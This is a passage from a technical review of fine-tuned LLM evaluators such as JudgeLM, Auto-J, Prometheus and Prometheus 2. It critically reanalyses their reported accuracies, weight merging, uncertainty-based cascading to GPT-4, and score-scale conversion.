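The wording of the prompts may explain the difference. For HaluEval, the researchers added only a few words to Auto-J's prompt, asking it to grade the response "about factuality". For SALAD-Bench, they replaced a whole instruction with a description of unsafe language, including insults and threats, and removed "tie" from the permitted verdicts. Auto-J may have applied the safety criterion or may only have stopped declaring ties, but in both cases it responded to a changed instruction.

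The scoring method may also have hidden some changes in the ratings. HaluEval and ToxicChat need a yes-or-no verdict, so the researchers searched for the cut-off that best turned each evaluator's ratings into one. If the adapted prompt lowered every rating by a point, accuracy would stay the same because the cut-off would drop by a point too. The researchers also did not run GPT-4 with the original prompt, so we can't tell how much the adapted prompts would help a judge that follows instructions well.

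Auto-J's weak response to named qualities is less surprising than it looks, because its developers had removed the criteria from its training prompts. Prometheus's results are more damaging, because every one of its training prompts included a rubric.

### Explanations and examples in the prompt

When Huang and colleagues told JudgeLM and PandaLM to write an explanation before the verdict, both kept to their original output format and put the verdict first. This is the study's most direct evidence of lost steerability. JudgeLM's accuracy on its own test fell only slightly, from 82.4% to 81.7%.

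Examples in the prompt didn't help the fine-tuned evaluators either. With two to four solved examples, JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's pairs dropped from 68.2% to 41.1%, while PandaLM's accuracy stayed at 69.0%.

The paper contrasts this with proprietary models, which it says improved "by a large margin" with both techniques. The figures in its own table are far less favorable:

| Judge | Plain prompt | Explanation first | With examples |
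|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, JudgeLM's pairs | 72.6% | 75.2% | 69.4% |
| GPT-3.5, PandaLM's pairs | 64.4% | 70.0% | 70.7% |
| GPT-4, PandaLM's pairs | 75.8% | 77.1% | 64.9% |

Explaining first helped in all three cases, though GPT-4 gained only 1.3 points. Examples helped GPT-3.5 on one test, hurt it on the other, and lowered GPT-4's score by 11 points, so fine-tuned evaluators aren't alone in failing to benefit from them. The difference from proprietary models seems to be that JudgeLM and PandaLM didn't change the order of their output when asked, whereas the GPT models improved when asked to explain first.

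PandaLM had little instruction-following ability to lose, because its base model was plain LLaMA. JudgeLM's base model was a chatbot that could already follow instructions to some extent.

### Three very different models learn the same labels

To support the classifier thesis, Huang and colleagues trained three models on each evaluator's data. The first was Vicuna-7B, which wrote its verdict as text. The second was Vicuna-7B with its output layer replaced. The new layer gave a probability for each possible verdict instead of each token in the vocabulary, or a single number for Prometheus's scores. This model could not write an explanation or use a new format, whatever the prompt. The third was a DeBERTa classifier about 20 times smaller than Vicuna.

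| Model | JudgeLM's pairs | PandaLM's pairs | Auto-J's pairs | Prometheus, training rubrics | Prometheus, new rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, writing text | 82.4% | 72.4% | 47.6% | 0.826 | 0.815 |
| Vicuna, classifying | 82.2% | 70.9% | 46.8% | 0.846 | 0.831 |
| DeBERTa, classifying | 81.3% | 72.3% | 31.7% | 0.835 | 0.813 |

The three did about equally well except on Auto-J's pairs, where DeBERTa did much worse. It can read only 512 tokens, and many of those pairs are longer. On Prometheus's tests, all three had higher correlations than GPT-4, whose correlations were about 0.74.

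A small classifier matched a language model on the in-domain tests, even though it can only choose from a fixed set of outputs and cannot write a sentence. A high score on these tests is therefore no evidence that an evaluator can follow a new instruction.

But the experiment does not show that the text-writing Vicuna had become a classifier, because two models can give the same verdicts on familiar prompts and behave quite differently on unfamiliar ones. To show that it had, Huang and colleagues would have had to give the text-writing model new instructions and compare it with the original Vicuna.

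They also compared the models' outputs with one another. On Prometheus's test, the scores of the three trained models correlated with each other at between 0.954 and 0.977, but with GPT-4's at only 0.623 to 0.630. They read this as a sign that all three "are inherently classifiers". There is a more ordinary explanation. If two judges' scores are each related to the labels but their errors are independent, then:

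correlation between the judges = (first judge's correlation with the labels) × (second judge's correlation with the labels)

For GPT-4 and the text-writing Vicuna, this gives 0.742 × 0.826, or 0.61, and for the other two models 0.63 and 0.62. The observed figures are almost the same, so GPT-4 and the trained models agree about as much as any two judges of that accuracy would if they had only the labels in common.

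The trained models agree with each other much more than the 0.70 or so that the formula predicts, so they must share errors. We should expect this from models that fit the same noisy labels. Some of GPT-4's responses didn't merit the score they were written to earn, and no model can predict those mismatches from the text, so all three learn the same predictable part of the label. This would happen whether or not Vicuna had kept its other abilities.

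### Do explanations matter during training?

The classifier results suggest that an evaluator can learn its labels without learning to explain them. Huang and colleagues added a test of this in the final version of the study. They retrained JudgeLM-7B to give only scores, or to give an explanation first, using explanations written either by GPT-4 or by OpenAI's reasoning model o1. On JudgeLM's pairs, accuracy was 82.7% with scores only, 82.3% with GPT-4's explanations and 78.0% with o1's. On the unfamiliar SALAD-Bench, the figures were 85.6%, 75.2% and 72.4%.

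They conclude that even high-quality reasoning doesn't help a fine-tuned evaluator. However, o1 wrote its explanations to justify scores that GPT-4 had already given, and such explanations may be poor training for deciding on a score.

Wang and colleagues had reported the opposite. PandaLM-7B was right 59.3% of the time after training on verdicts, reasons and model answers, but only 47.3% after training on verdicts alone. The lower figure looks like the result of a failed training run. The second response was better in 472 of the 999 test pairs (47.2%), so an evaluator that always answered "2" would have scored almost the same. The verdict-only model also had a very low F1 score, which falls when an evaluator misses the other verdicts. This suggests that it gave the same answer nearly every time. But Huang and colleagues' two classifiers, also trained on PandaLM's verdicts alone, scored 71%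 and 72%.

### What a comparison with GPT-4 leaves open

Comparing the four evaluators with GPT-4 is useful for someone choosing a judge, but it doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because GPT-4 also differs from them in size, base model and general training. The results for DeepSeek-V3, which the final version adds, show this clearly. This open model has no special training as a judge, but it is far larger than the evaluators and came close to GPT-4 on all the tests in the cross-comparison.

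Size accounts for some of the gap, because Huang and colleagues tested only the smallest version of JudgeLM. When Zhu and colleagues ran all three versions on PandaLM's pairs, the 7-billion-parameter version was right 65.1% of the time, the 13-billion version 69.0% and the 33-billion version 75.2%.

The most important control is to give each evaluator's base model the same prompts. Huang and colleagues didn't run it, but other papers allow a rough substitute. Auto-J 13B and Prometheus 13B are both fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-Chat 13B, so each can be compared with that model on the other's test.

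| Test | Llama-2-Chat 13B, untrained | Evaluator trained for a different test |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-J's pairs | 29.8% | Prometheus: 16.2% with both answers in one prompt, 47.8% scoring separately |
| Prometheus, training rubrics | 0.441 | Auto-J: 0.614 |
| Prometheus, new rubrics | 0.450 | Auto-J: 0.591 |

The untrained figure for Auto-J's pairs comes from Li and colleagues, and the other two come from the original Prometheus study. The papers used different prompts, so small differences wouldn't be meaningful, but these are large. Evaluator training made both models considerably better than their base model on an unfamiliar test when the test used a format they had been trained on. Auto-J had also been trained on single responses. When both answers were in one prompt, Prometheus did worse than its base model.

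That finding is narrower than the classifier thesis. Fine-tuning seems to have improved the models' judgment in general, but they can use it only in certain formats. JudgeLM's correlations of about 0.4 with Prometheus's scores are consistent with this. They are slightly below those of Llama-2-Chat 13B, which was not trained as an evaluator, although JudgeLM has a different and smaller base model.

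### CascadedEval: sending the doubtful half to GPT-4

The first version of the study proposed a remedy called CascadedEval. In it, a fine-tuned evaluator judges every case, and GPT-4 then rejudges the cases where the evaluator seems least sure. The final version omits the method and lists the lack of a solution among its limitations.

To measure how sure the evaluator is, Huang and colleagues used entropy, which is low when nearly all the probability falls on one token and high when many tokens share it. For an output of *T* tokens, with pₜ(v) as the probability of vocabulary token *v* at step *t*:

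H = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v)

Suppose the output is a single token, and the evaluator gives the three possible verdicts probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Using natural logarithms, *H* is about 0.39. With probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, it is about 1.08. (The paper elsewhere treats high values as a sign of confidence, so its authors must have reversed the sign at some point.)

Some outputs are easy to predict for any language model, so low entropy might have nothing to do with the evaluator's training. The method therefore subtracts the entropy of the base model on the same text:

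adjusted H = H(evaluator) − H(base model)

For example, the evaluator's entropy might be 0.4 in two cases, while the base model's is 1.0 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Subtracting the base model's entropy gives adjusted values of −0.6 and −0.1. Fine-tuning reduced the model's uncertainty much more in the first case, which suggests that case resembles the training data. CascadedEval would keep the evaluator's verdict in the first case and be more likely to send the second to GPT-4.

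The researchers sent half the cases to GPT-4, and the table gives average accuracy over SALAD-Bench and the three pairwise tests. They did not report the accuracy from sending a random half, but it should be midway between the evaluator's accuracy and GPT-4's.

| Who judges | With JudgeLM 7B | With Auto-J 13B |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator alone | 69.7% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4 on a random half (calculated) | 74.3% | 74.0% |
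| GPT-4 on the least certain half | 77.5% | 77.2% |
| GPT-4 alone | 78.9% | 78.9% |

CascadedEval came within two points of GPT-4 for half the price. Using GPT-4 on any half of the cases would have produced more than half of the improvement, and choosing the cases by entropy added about three points.

Subtracting the base model's entropy made almost no difference. Huang and colleagues measured the evaluators' accuracy on the half of the examples that each method rated as more certain. Averaged over the same four tests, JudgeLM scored 79.6% with plain entropy and 79.1% with the subtraction, while Auto-J scored 73.6% and 74.0%. A user could skip the subtraction and avoid running a second model.

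CascadedEval does little to improve steerability. Every test in the experiment asked for a choice between two responses, which both evaluators had learned to make. An evaluator may ignore a new instruction with high confidence, in which case the method would keep its verdict. The user also has to send half the texts to OpenAI, and so loses much of the privacy and stability that made an open judge attractive.

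### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Later studies have found further limits on how well fine-tuned evaluators generalize. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained three open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters to choose between a right and a wrong answer to mathematics problems and a broader set of multiple-choice questions. They trained some evaluators on answers from older, weaker models and others on answers from newer, stronger ones.

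On the mathematics problems, every evaluator trained on weak models' answers did worse when it judged strong models' answers, and nearly all those trained on strong models' answers did worse on weak ones. Strong models may make subtler mistakes, but that would explain only the first drop. Retraining on strong models' answers improved accuracy on them by up to 7.6 points. Nearly all the evaluators also did worse on new questions than on new answers to questions they had seen in training. Singh and colleagues kept the form of the verdict fixed, so even without a new instruction, the evaluators' accuracy depended on how closely a case resembled their training data.

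Two other papers from 2025 report more encouraging results. *FRABench and UFEval* (2025) fine-tunes an evaluator, UFEval, to judge separate qualities, or aspects. On tasks absent from its training, the paper reports 85% agreement with GPT-4o and 83% with people. UFEval also remained effective on new aspects, which the paper attributes to their overlap with familiar ones. These results are better than Prometheus's on single qualities, but a criterion unlike any in the training data would be a harder test.

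*Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) suggests that training a model to judge need not damage its other abilities. Its 32-billion-parameter evaluator, built in two stages from a Qwen2.5 base model, performed about as well as Qwen's own instruction-tuned version on tests of knowledge, reasoning and conversation. These results show that the evaluator has not degenerated into a classifier, but the tests don't measure whether it would change its verdicts when the grading prompt changes.

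*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares models before and after fine-tuning, which Huang and colleagues' study did not do. It fine-tuned models of different sizes on judgments and tested them on data similar to the training data and on FLASK, one of the unfamiliar tests from the original Prometheus study. Fine-tuning improved the smaller models on both. It improved the 70-billion-parameter models on the similar data but made them worse on FLASK.

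A small model may judge so poorly at first that almost any training on judgments improves it, whereas a large model has more general ability to lose. If so, the trade-off was milder for the evaluators of 2023, which had 7 or 13 billion parameters, than it would be for a large open model fine-tuned the same way today. The paper's published size comparison covers only two versions of one model, Latxa, so it is too early to treat this as a rule.

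## Prometheus 2: two formats merged into one evaluator

Huang and colleagues compared fine-tuned evaluators with GPT-4, but not with the models those evaluators had started from. *Prometheus 2*, by Kim and colleagues, makes that comparison for two open models from Mistral AI. It measures how well each one judged before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on one format, and after fine-tuning on two.

Prometheus 2 was meant to be a single open evaluator that could do both direct assessment and pairwise ranking, on any criterion the user wrote. Earlier evaluators, including the first Prometheus, had been trained to do only part of this. The two base models were Mistral-7B-Instruct and the larger Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, which has eight alternative sub-networks in each layer and uses two of them for each token.

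### Making pairs out of scores

The Feedback Collection, the training data for the first Prometheus, had five responses to each task, one for every score. Pairing these responses gave 10 pairs per task, or 200,000 pairs across the 20,000 tasks. In each pair, the response with the higher score wins. Kim and colleagues named the resulting dataset the Preference Collection. The correct verdict is "A" for half the pairs and "B" for the other half.

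Only the feedback was new. GPT-4 received each pair with the criterion, a reference answer and the verdict, and had to explain what the two responses shared and where they differed. It had to state the verdict last, presumably so that the evaluator would learn to compare before choosing. The pairwise prompts include the criterion but omit the descriptions of the five scores.

Five annotators checked 200 of the new items. The feedback agreed with the verdict in 99.5% of them and suited the criterion in 98.5%. The annotators also preferred it 88% of the time to the two old pieces of feedback placed end to end. The paper reports no check on whether the winning response was actually better. These verdicts are the weaker part of the data, because GPT-4 wrote each response to earn a given score and the response didn't always deserve it. Such mismatches are most likely to reverse the verdict when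 the two scores are a single point apart, as they are in four of every ten pairs. *M-Prometheus* (Pombal, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a multilingual successor, kept only five of the ten possible score pairings, and only one of those (5 against 4) has a one-point gap.

Each task still has only one criterion, so the evaluator never sees the same pair get opposite verdicts under different criteria.

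### Averaging two sets of weights

Kim and colleagues trained two evaluators from the same base model, one on the scores and one on the pairs, and then combined them by weight merging. With θ_d for the weights of the evaluator trained on direct assessment and θ_p for those of the one trained on pairwise ranking:

θ_final = α × θ_d + (1 − α) × θ_p

They set α to 0.5, which is a plain average. Here is the calculation for an imaginary model with two weights.

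| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Trained on scores | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Trained on pairs | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Merged, α = 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Merged, α = 0.3 | 1.26 | 2.36 |

Both kinds of training raised the first weight, so it is higher in the merged model too. They moved the second weight in opposite directions, so its merged value falls between the two. Merging needs no further training, and the merged model is no larger or slower than either evaluator. But the formula doesn't guarantee a good judge, because the average of two useful sets of weights can be useless. Merging is more likely to work when both models start from the same base and training hasn't moved either of them far from it.

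For Mixtral, the researchers used DARE, a variant that discards a random share of the changes training made to each model and enlarges the rest to compensate. The choice hardly mattered on Mistral, where the mean correlation over four direct-assessment tests was 0.660 with DARE and 0.652 with the plain average.

### Five judges from each base model

The next table compares the untrained models with evaluators trained in different ways. The first column of figures gives the average Pearson correlation with GPT-4's scores on Vicuna Bench, MT-bench and FLASK. The second gives the average share of pairs, excluding ties, on which the judge agreed with people. The pairs come from HHH Alignment (221 pairs about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness), the MT-bench votes and Auto-J's test.

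| Judge | Scores: correlation | Pairs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, prompted only | 0.417 | 64.1% |
| Mistral-7B, trained on scores | 0.539 | 64.8% |
| Mistral-7B, trained on pairs | – | 72.6% |
| Mistral-7B, trained on both together | 0.485 | 73.1% |
| Mistral-7B, merged | 0.610 | 73.3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, prompted only | 0.541 | 74.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, trained on scores | 0.625 | 64.4% |
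| Mixtral-8x7B, trained on pairs | – | 75.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, trained on both together | 0.595 | 75.3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, merged | 0.670 | 79.2% |

The merged models, released as Prometheus 2, did best in both columns, but much of their lead over the first Prometheus comes from the newer base models. Llama-2-Chat 7B, trained on the same Feedback Collection, averaged 0.405 on the three scoring tests. Using Mistral-7B as the base model instead raised the average to 0.539, and merging added another 0.071.

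On FLASK, which also has human scores, the larger Prometheus 2 reached a correlation of 0.555 with those scores. Kim and colleagues say this roughly halves the gap between GPT-4 (0.679) and the best earlier open evaluator, which they take to be the first Prometheus (0.449). Their own results put Auto-J higher, at 0.473, so the reduction is closer to 40%.

Training also made the judges more consistent. The researchers had each judge score the same responses three times and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect. On FLASK, agreement rose from 0.70 for untrained Mixtral to 0.79 for the merged model, compared with 0.84 for GPT-4. Pairwise verdicts also contradicted one another less often. If B beats A and C beats B, then C should beat A. Verdicts followed this rule 90.5% of the time for untrained Mixtral and 96.8% for the merged model, although the pairs in that test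 resembled the training data.

### Mixtral's ten-point loss

Two rows of the table seem to give the cleanest measurement of the trade-off from this period, because both use the same base model. Training Mixtral on direct assessment alone raised its average correlation from 0.541 to 0.625 and cut its pairwise accuracy from 74.6% to 64.4%. The table lists 74.6%, but the three untrained accuracies average 74.1%, so the loss is slightly under ten points. Mistral-7B's correlation also rose, but its average pairwise accuracy didn't fall.

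The separate tests are less tidy than the averages.

| Judge | HHH Alignment | MT-bench votes | Auto-J's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, prompted only | 67.4% | 63.8% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-7B, trained on scores | 73.3% | 56.8% | 64.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, prompted only | 77.4% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, trained on scores | 74.2% | 53.1% | 65.9% |

Mistral lost seven points on the MT-bench votes, but its gains elsewhere offset the loss. Mixtral lost 18 points on those votes and only three on HHH Alignment, where three points is about seven pairs.

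The main comparison doesn't include an explanation of how a model trained only to give scores chose between two responses. The only description of such a procedure is in the appendix and the consistency test that goes with it. There the judge scores each response in a separate prompt, and its choice counts as correct if the response that people preferred gets the higher score. The blank cells in the main table suggest that the same procedure was used there. They are where scoring results would go for the models trained only on pairs, which fits a method that turns two scores into a choice, since that can't be done in reverse.

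If so, the comparison changed both the model and the method of choosing, and the method makes a large difference. Kim and colleagues ran five judges with both methods, and these are the averages over the same three tests.

| Judge | Choosing between two responses | Scoring each one separately |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 84.7% | 68.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus (proprietary) | 85.0% | 69.4% |
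| Prometheus 2, from Mixtral | 79.2% | 69.9% |
| Prometheus 2, from Mistral | 73.3% | 68.5% |
| Auto-J 13B | 73.8% | 47.4% |

GPT-4 lost 16 points with no change to its weights. Equal scores probably explain much of this. In the first Prometheus study, Kim and colleagues had repeated the scoring until one response won, but the successor's description mentions no repeats, and under its rule a tie counts as an error. Auto-J's results support that reading, since it was right less than half the time on all three tests, which is hard to explain unless ties counted against it. With *t* for the share of pairs that get equal scores and *q* for accuracy on the rest:

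accuracy = (1 − t) × q

A judge that ties on 20% of pairs and is right on 80% of the others has an accuracy of 64% if ties count as errors, or 74% if a coin toss settles them. These figures are hypothetical, but they match Mixtral's before and after, so ties alone could produce a loss of that size. A 20% tie rate is plausible, since GPT-4 tied on about 21% of the LLMBar pairs when Zeng and colleagues had it give scores.

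This would also explain why only the stronger model, Mixtral, seemed to get worse. After training on scores, both models were at 64% to 65%, not far below GPT-4's result with the same method. When choosing directly, untrained Mistral was already at that level, so it showed no drop, while untrained Mixtral was ten points higher.

A fair test would have untrained Mixtral score the responses separately too. The paper comes close in a version of the MT-bench and Auto-J tests that includes ties, where every judge scored each response separately. Untrained Mixtral agreed with people on 51.9% of the MT-bench pairs and 53.8% of the Auto-J pairs, while the merged model agreed on 55.1% and 58.4%. Evaluator training therefore brought a small gain when the judging method was the same, although these figures are for the merged model and not the one trained on scores alone.

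The ten-point loss matters to someone who has a scoring evaluator and wants rankings from it, because prompting the original Mixtral would have worked better. It is much weaker evidence that training damaged Mixtral's ability to compare two responses or to follow an instruction to do so. The loss would show such damage if the researchers gave the score-trained model an ordinary pairwise prompt, but nothing in the paper indicates that they did.

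### Why merging beat joint training

Training one model on both datasets together, the obvious way to get an evaluator for both formats, worked reasonably well on pairs. But for both base models, it gave lower average correlations than training on scores alone. For Mixtral, the drop comes entirely from MT-bench, where the correlation fell from 0.664 to 0.560 on 320 judgments, so it might not recur in a second training run. Merging's advantage over joint training is more reliable because it appears on all three scoring tests with both base models.

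Kim and colleagues describe the problem as negative transfer, in which learning one task harms another. Their best guess about why merging avoids it is that scoring and ranking are similar enough for one set of weights to handle both, but different enough to interfere when a model learns them at the same time.

The balance of the data may be a simpler cause. The Preference Collection has twice as many examples as the Feedback Collection, so if a joint run used both in full, two-thirds of its examples would have been pairs. Merging with α at 0.5 gives the two evaluators equal weight. Mistral's results fit this explanation, since joint training matched merging on pairs and fell behind only on scores. Mixtral's fit it less well, because joint training was also four points behind on pairs. A joint run with equal numbers of pairs and scores would have tested this explanation, but the paper doesn't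 include one.

The researchers also tested whether merging works only because averaging several models can cancel out their individual errors, an effect known as ensembling. They merged two Mistral evaluators trained on the same scores with different random seeds, then did the same with two evaluators trained on pairs.

| Mistral-7B evaluators | Scores: correlation | Pairs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
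| One, trained on scores | 0.539 | 64.8% |
| Two merged, both trained on scores | 0.517 | 64.1% |
| One, trained on pairs | – | 72.6% |
| Two merged, both trained on pairs | – | 72.2% |
| Two merged, one of each | 0.610 | 73.3% |

Merging two evaluators trained on the same format gave slightly worse results, so averaging alone isn't enough to produce the gain. Extra data isn't enough either, because the jointly trained model was trained on all the data and scored worse than a model trained on only a third of it. The gain seems to require both the second format and separate training.

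The benefit of merging also went mostly to scoring. Adding the pairwise evaluator raised Mistral's correlation on scores by 0.071, while adding the scoring evaluator raised accuracy on pairs by less than a point. Scoring results were best when α, the scoring evaluator's weight in the merge, was 0.5, and pairwise results were best when it was 0.3.

Later work found that merging had a similar advantage over joint training when the evaluators differed by language instead of format. *Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to score responses in six languages and measured agreement with the correct scores by weighted Cohen's kappa. One jointly trained evaluator averaged 0.69, while a merger of six single-language evaluators averaged 0.72. The six separate evaluators averaged 0.73 when each judged its own language, so merging reduced the loss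 from combining languages but did not improve on separate evaluators. In Telugu, the merged evaluator did worse than the jointly trained one, with 0.64 against 0.68.

### Whether open models judge badly without training

The limitations section of the *Prometheus 2* paper contains the original statement of the trade-off. Kim and colleagues write that their model can only score responses from 1 to 5 or choose between A and B, while some users will want scores out of 10, a ranking of five responses or a checklist. They say that proprietary models can judge in any format that a prompt describes well, but that open models can't judge well without training and, once trained on one or two formats, lose the flexibility to use others.

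Their own results only partly support the claim about untrained models. The first three columns below show correlations with GPT-4's scores, and the fourth shows correlations with human scores. The in-domain test resembles the training data of both Prometheus models.

| Judge | Vicuna Bench | MT-bench | FLASK | FLASK, human | In-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 70B, untrained | 0.350 | 0.178 | 0.388 | 0.317 | 0.592 |
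| Mistral-7B, untrained | 0.486 | 0.284 | 0.448 | 0.377 | 0.586 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, untrained | 0.566 | 0.551 | 0.483 | 0.420 | 0.673 |
| Prometheus 13B | 0.492 | 0.404 | 0.462 | 0.449 | 0.860 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (proprietary) | 0.335 | 0.183 | 0.437 | 0.450 | 0.594 |

Llama 2 fits the claim well, but Mixtral does not. Without evaluator training, Mixtral beat the first Prometheus on all three tests scored by GPT-4 and clearly lost to it only on the in-domain test. GPT-3.5 Turbo trailed both models on those four tests and did about as well as Prometheus against human scores. Even untrained Mistral-7B beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on the first three. In pairwise comparisons, untrained Mixtral averaged 74.1% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 72.7%. The correlations don't reflect the untrained models' tendency to give unreadable verdicts, because the researchers re-ran every prompt until the verdict was readable.

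Claude 3 Opus's scores had correlations of 0.69 to 0.74 with GPT-4's on these tests, and no open model without evaluator training came near that. But the gap reflected the models' strength rather than their licences, since GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is proprietary, was also among the weak models.

By the following year, open models without evaluator training had overtaken Prometheus 2 at choosing the better of two responses. Pombal and colleagues tested it on RewardBench, which has about 3,000 pairs of responses covering conversation, reasoning and safety. The smaller Prometheus 2 model was right 72.1% of the time and the larger one 74.1%. Qwen2.5, a general-purpose open model, scored 78.2% with 7 billion parameters and 82.4% with 14 billion.

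The same study fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on scores and pairs in several languages, which gives another comparison between trained and untrained versions of the same base model. This time, both the untrained and the trained models had to choose between two answers. The table shows each model's accuracy on RewardBench in English and how well its scores ranked translations of literary texts, measured by Kendall's tau, a rank correlation with human judgments.

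| Size | RewardBench, untrained | RewardBench, trained | Translations, untrained | Translations, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 69.4% | 70.3% | 0.154 | 0.408 |
| 7 billion | 78.2% | 76.8% | 0.177 | 0.435 |
| 14 billion | 82.4% | 79.7% | 0.311 | 0.479 |

Training greatly improved the scoring of translations, which the training data included. On general English pairs, the two larger models lost between one and three points, while the smallest lost nothing. This trade-off resembles Mixtral's but is far milder, and a change in the method of choosing can't explain it here. Training also made the scores more useful for picking the best of 30 candidate answers. Answers picked by the trained 14-billion-parameter model beat the original outputs 64.4% of the time, compared with 54.6% for answers picked by untrained Qwen2.5.

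### The claim about lost flexibility

Kim and colleagues say their model is restricted to a scale from 1 to 5, but every direct-assessment result in the paper uses that scale, the same one used in training. The restriction may well be true, given how they built the data, but the paper doesn't measure how badly the model would do on another scale, such as a score out of 10.

Giving the right kind of verdict in both formats doesn't show that an evaluator follows the sentence specifying the output either, because it could choose the kind of verdict from the number of responses in the prompt alone. The two prompt templates on the model card, *prometheus 7b v2.0*, differ in much more than that sentence. One contains a single response and five score descriptions, while the other contains two responses and no score descriptions. They also open with different system messages.

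The paper does report one case of judges disobeying that sentence. The researchers also tried task arithmetic, a merging method that adds the changes from training back onto the base model. The resulting evaluators often answered with a whole number when the prompt called for "A" or "B". (The published formula for task arithmetic simplifies to the plain average above, so the software must have combined the changes in some other proportion.) Yet these evaluators had the highest average pairwise accuracy of the six merging methods tried on Mistral, at 78.9%. The researchers presumably re-ran the invalid answers, as they did for the untrained models, so a judge could score high accuracy even if it often broke the output format.

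Kim and colleagues came closest to measuring flexibility when they compared the evaluator's correlations with human scores on FLASK with and without a reference answer. Every scoring example in training included a reference answer, so a prompt without one differs from the scoring prompts the evaluator was trained on.

| Judge | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B, untrained | 0.386 | 0.377 |
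| Prometheus 2, from Mixtral | 0.555 | 0.411 |
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 0.374 | 0.331 |
| Prometheus 2, from Mistral | 0.545 | 0.425 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 0.679 | 0.616 |

Removing the reference lowered the trained Mixtral's performance by 0.144 and the untrained model's by 0.009. The trained model may have become dependent on a familiar prompt, or it may have learned to use references well and so lost more without them. Either way, training made it more sensitive to this change, but it still outperformed its base model on the unfamiliar prompt.

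*Flex-Judge* (2025) supports the general claim more directly, though for a different kind of judge, one trained on written reasoning and then applied to images and other media. It reports that models trained without varied formats often failed to follow instructions when the evaluation setup changed slightly, while its own judge, trained on several formats, followed the prompt.

Kim and colleagues also suggested supporting new formats by training a separate evaluator for each one and merging them all, but they left that for future work. Someone would still have to build a training set for every new format, whereas a judge that followed its evaluation instruction would need only a new sentence in the prompt.

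## What happens when the rating scale changes

Prometheus 2 can score only from 1 to 5, a limit that Kim and colleagues listed among its shortcomings. That might not matter much, because a user who needs marks out of 10 could keep the five-point prompt and convert the results. With *s* for a score from 1 to 5:

s′ = 1 + 9(s − 1)/4

The formula stretches the four steps between 1 and 5 over the nine between 1 and 10, so the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 become 1, 3.25, 5.5, 7.75 and 10. The order of the responses and every Pearson correlation stay the same, but the converted scores can only take these five values. Two responses that both earned a 4 are still tied, now at 7.75, and a pass mark of 6 passes the same responses as a pass mark of 7.

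Ties make it hard for a judge to pick the best of several responses. *ALMA* (2024), which describes a way to train chat models with little human labelling, reports that a 1-5 scale was too coarse for this. The team had people rate two responses to each of 2,000 prompts from 0 to 10, then trained the judge on those ratings. They noted that several responses might still all get a 9.

### Recovering the values in between

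Before a judge writes its score, it assigns a probability to each score it could write. A program can read these probabilities and average the scores, weighting each one by its probability:

weighted score = Σ k × p(k), summed over every score *k* on the scale

The probabilities *p(k)* must first be rescaled to sum to 1, because the model also gives some probability to tokens that aren't scores. If a judge puts 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 5, the weighted score is 4.4, which converts to 8.65 out of 10. *ALMA* used this method on its 0-10 scale to get scores such as 9.21. Models with one output per level give these probabilities directly.

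A weighted score can hide how uncertain a judge is. A judge that puts 85% of its probability on a 5, the best rating, and 15% on a 1, the worst, also averages 4.4. *Judging the Judges*, a 2026 paper by Liu, Harrington and colleagues (not the 2024 study of dummy answers with the same title), therefore also computes the variance of the distribution and defines the judge's confidence as 1/(1 + variance). The first judge has a variance of 0.24 and the second 2.04, which gives confidences of 0.81 and 0.33.

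The method needs token probabilities, which anyone running an open model can get but users of a hosted service may not. Liu, Harrington and colleagues couldn't get them for Google's Gemini, and the service they used for DeepSeek-V3.1 later stopped supplying them. They also kept to a 1-5 scale because their program reads only one token and a 10 has two digits. Software can handle a 10 by multiplying the probability of a "1" by the probability that a "0" follows it.

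Prometheus's feedback may already state the score. If it does, the model will put nearly all its probability on that number, and the weighted score will be close to a whole number. Running the judge several times and averaging the scores would avoid this, but each run takes as much compute as the first.

### New levels need new descriptions

Converting a score to a new scale doesn't account for what the new scores mean. Suppose a teacher grading explanations of why the sky is blue wants a ten-point scale, where a 7 means that a ten-year-old would stumble over one word and an 8 means that the child would know every word but couldn't repeat the argument. A judge's 4 on a five-point scale converts to 7.75, but this doesn't show which description fits the explanation, because the judge never read either one.

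Probability weighting doesn't help with this. A weighted score of 4.4 means the judge split its probability between the descriptions of a 4 and a 5, so it isn't evidence that the response meets a standard halfway between them. Converting a five-point score to yes or no is easier, but the user still has to decide whether a 3 counts as a yes.

Conversion also assumes that a judge asked for a score out of 10 would have given the converted score. Several studies have tested this by having the same judge score the same responses on more than one scale.

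### Five small judges on four scales

*Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators* (Lee, Hong and Thorne, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and four open 7-billion-parameter models: Llama-2-Chat, Mistral-Instruct, Zephyr and Tulu 2. The judges scored 1,000 responses for each of four criteria (harmlessness, helpfulness, factuality and conciseness). They used four scales: 1-5, 1-10, yes/no, and five options from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree".

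The study measured two kinds of consistency. Self-consistency is how well a judge agrees with itself when it scores the same response five times on one scale. Inter-scale consistency is how well its scores on one scale agree with its scores on another. Both use Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

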